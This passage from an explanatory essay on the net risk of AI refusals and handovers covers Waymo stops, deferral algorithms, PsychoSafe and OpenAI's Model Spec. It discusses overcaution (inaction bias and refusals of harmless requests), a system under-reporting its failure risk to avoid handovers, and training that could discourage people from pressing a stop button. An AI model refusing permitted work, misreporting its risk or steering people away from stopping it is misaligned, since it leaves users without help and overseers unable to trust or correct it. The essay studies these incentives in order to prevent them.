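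Better records could fill several of the gaps. Waymo has sent the state regulator detailed data on its stops but claims the data is confidential, and SFMTA has asked the regulator to release such data. Ambulance and hospital records could show what happened to the patient. Waymo could also replay the stops at dark junctions in simulation, with the cars setting off immediately, to estimate roughly how many collisions the waiting prevented, which would be much better than leaving that entry blank.

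### If the alternative can't be observed

Net risk can't be measured for a single event, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. No study will establish whether a particular Waymo car would have hit someone if it had crossed a particular junction without waiting.

Researchers can often estimate the average effect of a policy across many events, which is usually what a designer needs. Doctors don't know whether a given patient would have recovered without a drug, but they can compare groups of patients with and without it. Where groups are too small or a trial would be unethical, researchers have to rely on simulation and should publish a range instead of a single figure. If the whole range favours one policy, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision.

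The usual way of counting harm also depends on an unobserved alternative. A company that stops counting at the moment of handover in effect assumes that the handover caused none of the harm that followed. The slow and sometimes violent responses of surprised drivers in simulators are evidence against this strong assumption. The objection to relying on an unobserved alternative is strongest for very rare disasters, where even a careful range may be too wide to guide anyone.

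### Why attribution is still necessary

Engineers and courts also need to know what caused a particular harm. A net-risk study might find that a fleet's new stopping rule had increased injuries, but it wouldn't identify the faulty part. Cruise could correct its cars' behaviour after the San Francisco dragging accident because engineers traced the sequence of errors. A court needs to know what caused a victim's injury to decide whether a company owes that person money.

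Insurers also need to trace harm to its cause. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Its advantage over drivers of the newest cars was nearly as large. An insurer can set a premium from these figures, but they include only harm that leads someone to claim against the company. A patient whose ambulance arrived late may never learn that a robotaxi was in the way.

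Companies can keep both kinds of record and use the one that fits the decision. SFMTA argues that preparing for the next emergency matters more than precise attribution. The city can require a plan for clearing stalled cars without first proving why each one stopped, but Waymo's engineers need to know why to decide what to repair.

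## Training systems to count harm after the handover

Measuring net risk reduces it only if developers also change how they build their systems. In most training, developers score only what the system itself does, so harm that follows a refusal or a handover doesn't affect what the system learns.

### Why ordinary training favours stepping back

Suppose a company trains a driving function in a simulator and ends each run when the function disengages. A crash two seconds later doesn't count toward the score, so training pushes the function to disengage whenever a crash looks likely. Language models have a similar problem, because the person or program that grades a reply has no record of what the user did next. Developers mark down needless refusals, which helps, but the grader still has to guess how much a refusal would harm the user.

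Suppose a helpful answer scores 1, a harmful answer scores −10 and a refusal scores 0. If the chance of a harmful answer is p, answering has an expected score of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Refusing scores better when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Now let u be the average value, on the same scale, of what happens to the user after a refusal. The model should then refuse when

p > (1 − u)/11.

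If refusals usually leave people worse off and u is −0.5, the threshold rises to about 14 per cent. If most people go on to find better help and u is 0.3, it falls to about 6 per cent. Counting what happens after a refusal can therefore make a system either more or less cautious. Leaving it out is the same as assuming that u is zero for everyone.

There is some evidence that training makes language models favour inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans answered moral dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than the Americans did, even when acting might have helped more people.

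404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people answering questions about helping others chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The language models tested also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. They were biased towards answering "no" as well, so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

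To find the source of these biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without such tuning and one tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. Maier told Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, that the biases came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

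This fits the idea that training rewards stepping back, but it doesn't show that the reason is that training leaves out what happens afterward. People who rate replies may like cautious advice enough to reward it even if they knew the consequences. The comparison also covered only one family of models, and advising a person not to act is different from refusing a request or handing over a task.

### Handing over before the damage is done

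The basic deferral rules compare the model with the human one case at a time. But a doctor treating a long illness makes a series of decisions, each of which affects which options remain. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presents a method that compares deferring now with deferring one step later.

At each step the method estimates two long-term outcomes. V(wait) is the expected outcome if the machine makes the current decision, and V(defer) is the expected outcome if the human makes it. Both allow for later deferrals. If c is the cost of using the human, the method defers when

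P[V(wait) < V(defer) − c] > τ,

where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. In words, it defers when waiting is sufficiently likely to turn out worse. Joshi and colleagues suggest a lower c in critical care than for a chronic illness, so that the machine defers more readily.

The algorithm learns from past records because experimenting on patients would be unsafe. Many models of how a patient's condition changes are compatible with those records, so the algorithm samples a number of them. It starts with a rule that never defers and works backwards from the last decision to the first. For every possible condition of the patient, it calculates the outcomes of deferring and not deferring under each sampled model. It uses the share of models in which deferring gives the better outcome as its estimate of the probability in the formula.

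In the simplest test, an imaginary patient moves through eight states over 15 steps. State 6 loses 5 points and every other state earns 1. The machine's choices in states 2, 3 and 4 make state 6 more likely. The full method deferred in those three states, while a version that counted only the next reward deferred in state 6, when the harm had already occurred.

| Test (higher scores are better) | Machine alone | Expert alone | Best one-case-at-a-time method | Long-term method | Share of decisions deferred by the long-term method |
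|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary patient | −1.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 46% |

In the first HIV case, both older methods did worse than never deferring, and the new method's lead over the expert is within the margin of error. In the diabetes simulator, the better older method did nearly as well as the new one, because the effects of treatment appear quickly and looking far ahead adds little.

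No clinician made live decisions in these tests. The diabetes "clinician" was a program. In the HIV tests, which used the records of about 33,000 patients, the "expert" was a treatment taken from medical guidelines or from doctors working with the researchers. Neither needed time to prepare, so early handovers helped only because the patient was in a better condition. A driver who took over early would benefit from both a safer situation and more time to prepare.

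Joshi and colleagues also designed the method to show the human where its uncertainty comes from. It separates uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty caused by an unpredictable patient. In one diabetes example, more data could have removed only about 1 per cent of the uncertainty, so a doctor would know to watch the patient closely. The crew of Air France 447 received no comparable explanation when the autopilot disconnected.

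### Allowing for tired and changing people

The fatigue-aware method that Zhang and colleagues at the University of Surrey published in April 2026 allows for an expert who tires. It assumes that a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along the curve

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))).

Here n is the number of cases the person has handled, m is the workload at which accuracy falls fastest, and k sets how steeply it falls. Cases the AI answers do not add to n.

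Training aims to maximise correct answers while keeping the human's share of cases between two limits. For example, limits of 55 and 65 per cent leave the AI with roughly 40 per cent of cases. The algorithm tries deferral policies on simulated sessions and reinforces those that produce more correct answers. One penalty grows if the system defers too often, and another grows if it defers too rarely.

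The researchers scored each method by its average accuracy over every division of work, from all-human to all-AI. On a set of everyday images, the new method scored 74.0 and the best older one 71.0. On images of colon tissue, they scored 84.1 and 83.2. The new method's lead was larger when people tired quickly. It was 5 points when their simulated accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to below 50 within 80 cases, and less than 1 point when their accuracy stayed above 80 per cent.

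Even the test described as a human study used simulated experts. It applied a published curve, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings, to the colon images. It also assumed that every case is equally tiring, which is unlikely when the AI passes the difficult ones to the experts.

Mou and colleagues, writing in November 2026, aim to minimise total errors over a working session, whether the system or the human answers, without assuming a particular curve. One version of their algorithm learns a separate deferral rule for each point in the session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, including whether the human was right the last time the system deferred.

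This method raised accuracy from 90.4 to about 93.8 per cent with a simulated expert based on an image annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply. When the researchers replayed 200 real answers from each of three annotators, in their original order, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In a chest X-ray test, the researchers exaggerated a simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the improvement there is a poor guide to what a hospital could expect.

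Most of the benefit came from learning when accuracy usually drops. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert unexpectedly did worse for a while.

The replay came closest to testing any of these methods on real people, but the annotators had labelled every picture without an AI. Someone who saw only the deferred pictures might tire more slowly. They might also answer differently if told that the AI had deferred, as participants did in the experiments with wildlife photographs and patient cases. None of the three methods models the few seconds of notice that a driver gets, although developers could replace workload in the formula with the time remaining.

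### Judging the answer instead of the request

Traditional refusal training teaches a language model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either comply or decline. OpenAI's alternative, safe completions, focuses training on whether the reply is safe. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the model first learns to reason about written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones. It also rewards indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

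Suppose an administrator asks how a piece of malware keeps restarting. A model that judges only the request might refuse because it involves malware. A model trained on safe completions could explain how to find and remove the entry that restarts the malware, but leave out anything that would make it harder to detect. The administrator would still have to do the rest of the work, but with much more information.

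OpenAI tested this training in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with the older o3. It found that the training made models more helpful and safer on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the training caused these improvements.

Safe completions make a refusal less likely to leave someone with nothing, but the score still depends on the text of the reply. A grader can see that a partial answer is safe and informative, but can't see, for example, that an administrator needed the missing part before an intruder came back.

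*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative approach, in which the model still refuses the same requests but is steered towards offering explanations and constructive alternatives when it does. This suits requests where even partial help would be dangerous, but does less for people whose legitimate requests the model should have answered.

### What PsychoSafe's 28 per cent means

Better refusals matter most to people in distress. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) drew on crisis support and brief counselling to design a refusal with four parts: a supportive "no", a short calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help, and a hopeful closing. They wrote 14 of these replies and matched them to 8,019 prompts about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence.

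The researchers tried two ways of getting Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model, to reply like this. In one, they put detailed instructions in its system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation. In the other, they fine-tuned it on about 7,000 of the examples. A larger language model judged the replies to 500 prompts on four criteria, weighted equally in the overall score. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test of harmless requests that look unsafe and unsafe requests with similar wording.

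| Measure | Generic prompt | PsychoSafe prompt | Fine-tuned, generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Referred to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Use of psychological methods (1–5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall score (0–100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

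The prompt produced the reported 28 per cent improvement, from 71.9 to 92.0. Fine-tuning produced a smaller gain and made replies less relevant. The fine-tuned model sometimes treated a victim or witness as someone planning violence. It also refused few of the unsafe requests in the separate test, probably because its training did not cover those subjects.

The prompt helped, but it also nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests. Someone who asks an innocent question may be refused more kindly, but they still don't get an answer.

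The scoring also favours handovers. A reply earns half the marks just by refusing and naming an outside service, whether or not anyone there can help. More frequent referrals account for nearly 8 of the 20 points gained. Since many people do not follow up a referral even after speaking to a crisis line, a higher score does not necessarily mean that more people get help.

Barmina and colleagues checked the judge against two human raters on 50 replies. Agreement was 0.57 with one and 0.61 with the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers say their ratings are not direct evidence of users' safety, and that measuring it would require a study of people's outcomes with proper safeguards. The method is a promising candidate for such a study, especially if they first reduce its over-refusals.

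### What OpenAI's written guidance asks for

Developers also write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026. One is minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

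If stopping counts as an action, its foreseeable consequences include the harm that follows a refusal or an abandoned task. Under that reading, the guidance would account for net risk. But models also need examples of how to apply a value, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

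Whether a system should stop partway through a task is often hard to judge. Suppose the software agent in the earlier example, which moves a hospital's records to a new server, is unsure whether it may delete the originals. Asking before it starts takes five minutes of someone's time, but stopping halfway at two in the morning may leave staff with records split between the two servers until somebody reads its message.

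The agent should therefore raise any doubts it can foresee before it begins. If a new doubt arises midway, it should usually bring the records into a consistent state and then ask. But if it thinks the transfer may be corrupting the records, it should stop at once, because every further batch could add to the damage.

A half-finished task is not a reason to resist a person who wants the agent to stop. OpenAI's new Model Spec includes a principle of cooperating when humans monitor, correct or stop the AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). An agent can follow this principle and still report that the records are split between two servers, so the person can decide what to do next.

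### Whether penalties would make systems carry on

If training penalises handovers, a system will make fewer of them and may skip some that would have saved lives. California's old disengagement score gave companies a similar incentive. How serious this danger is depends on whether the penalty applies to the handover itself or to the harm that follows.

A fixed penalty on every handover raises the threshold for handing over, as the term for the human's time did in the earlier rule for fallible receivers. Suppose an attentive driver fails 5 per cent of the time and the handover penalty is a tenth of the crash penalty. The threshold rises from 5 to 15 per cent, so the car keeps driving at a 14 per cent risk of a crash, nearly three times the risk of handing over. If training instead counts the crashes that follow handovers, the threshold stays at 5 per cent. The objection is therefore strong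 against a fixed handover penalty but much weaker against counting harm.

The deferral methods described above discourage handovers, through Joshi and colleagues' cost c and the fatigue-aware method's upper limit. This is reasonable when it reflects the value of a specialist's time, but it becomes dangerous if a manager discourages handovers further to save money without checking which cases the machine then keeps.

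Penalising handovers could also teach a system to understate its risk of failure. Suppose a system reports a probability r that it will fail, and training gives it a penalty of (r − y)², where y is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this penalty is lowest when r equals the true probability, p. Now suppose that any report above 10 per cent triggers a handover, which adds a penalty of 0.01. Reporting exactly 10 per cent avoids the added penalty but raises the average penalty for inaccuracy by (p − 0.1)². That increase is less than 0.01 when p is between 10 and 20 per cent, so training would favour reporting 10 per cent for every true risk in that range.

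Developers can avoid this by training the risk estimate only for accuracy and using a separate rule to decide when to hand over. They can also check whether the system under-reports risk. If a car fails in 15 per cent of the situations where it reported a 10 per cent risk, its estimates are too low, whatever the cause.

These calculations show what the incentives favour, not how strongly a real system would respond to them.

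### Comparing the remedies

Early warnings can give receivers more time, but a fixed bonus for them would encourage a system to warn about everything. It is better to score the whole trip, so that an early warning improves the score only if it reduces harm by the end. Joshi and colleagues' method hands over early for this reason, without any bonus. The score should also cover many trips, because a driver may take weeks to start ignoring a car that gives too many false alarms.

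Training on what happens to the receiver is the most direct remedy, but few developers have the data it needs. A company could train on the same simulated drivers and follow-up answers that researchers would use to measure net risk, but the system would also learn from errors in that data. For example, if the simulated drivers are more alert than real ones, the system may learn to hand over too late.

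A system that learns from receivers can also miss changes in their performance. Mou and colleagues note that their system observes a person's accuracy only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that a tired expert has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. A hospital could do this fairly safely by having both the radiologist and the model read some of the scans. A car could request a practice handover on an empty, straight road, which would also help the driver keep up their skills. It should never request one at roadworks just to collect data.

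The same method sends fewer cases to people it rates as unreliable, which reduces human oversight if the model is the one making mistakes, so Mou and colleagues say experts should still be able to override it. They also want developers to use records of a person's accuracy only for deferral decisions, since an employer could otherwise use them to monitor staff.

Training should not penalise a person's decision to intervene. If a system lost points whenever someone pressed a stop button, training would favour behaviour that made people less likely to press it, such as giving fewer warnings. But if training ignored everything connected with an intervention, a car could drive dangerously until its driver grabbed the wheel, and the resulting crash would not affect its score. Developers can prevent this by penalising the danger the car created before the driver acted, without penalising the intervention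 itself.

Some interventions will be mistakes, as in the Texas crash where the driver overrode Autopilot. Engineers can reduce that risk by designing the car to treat an order to stop differently from a request to take over driving. A Level 4 car may already delay a handover that would be dangerous, but it could always obey an order to stop, in the safest way available. If engineers build the stop control separately from the software that learns to drive, training can't weaken it.
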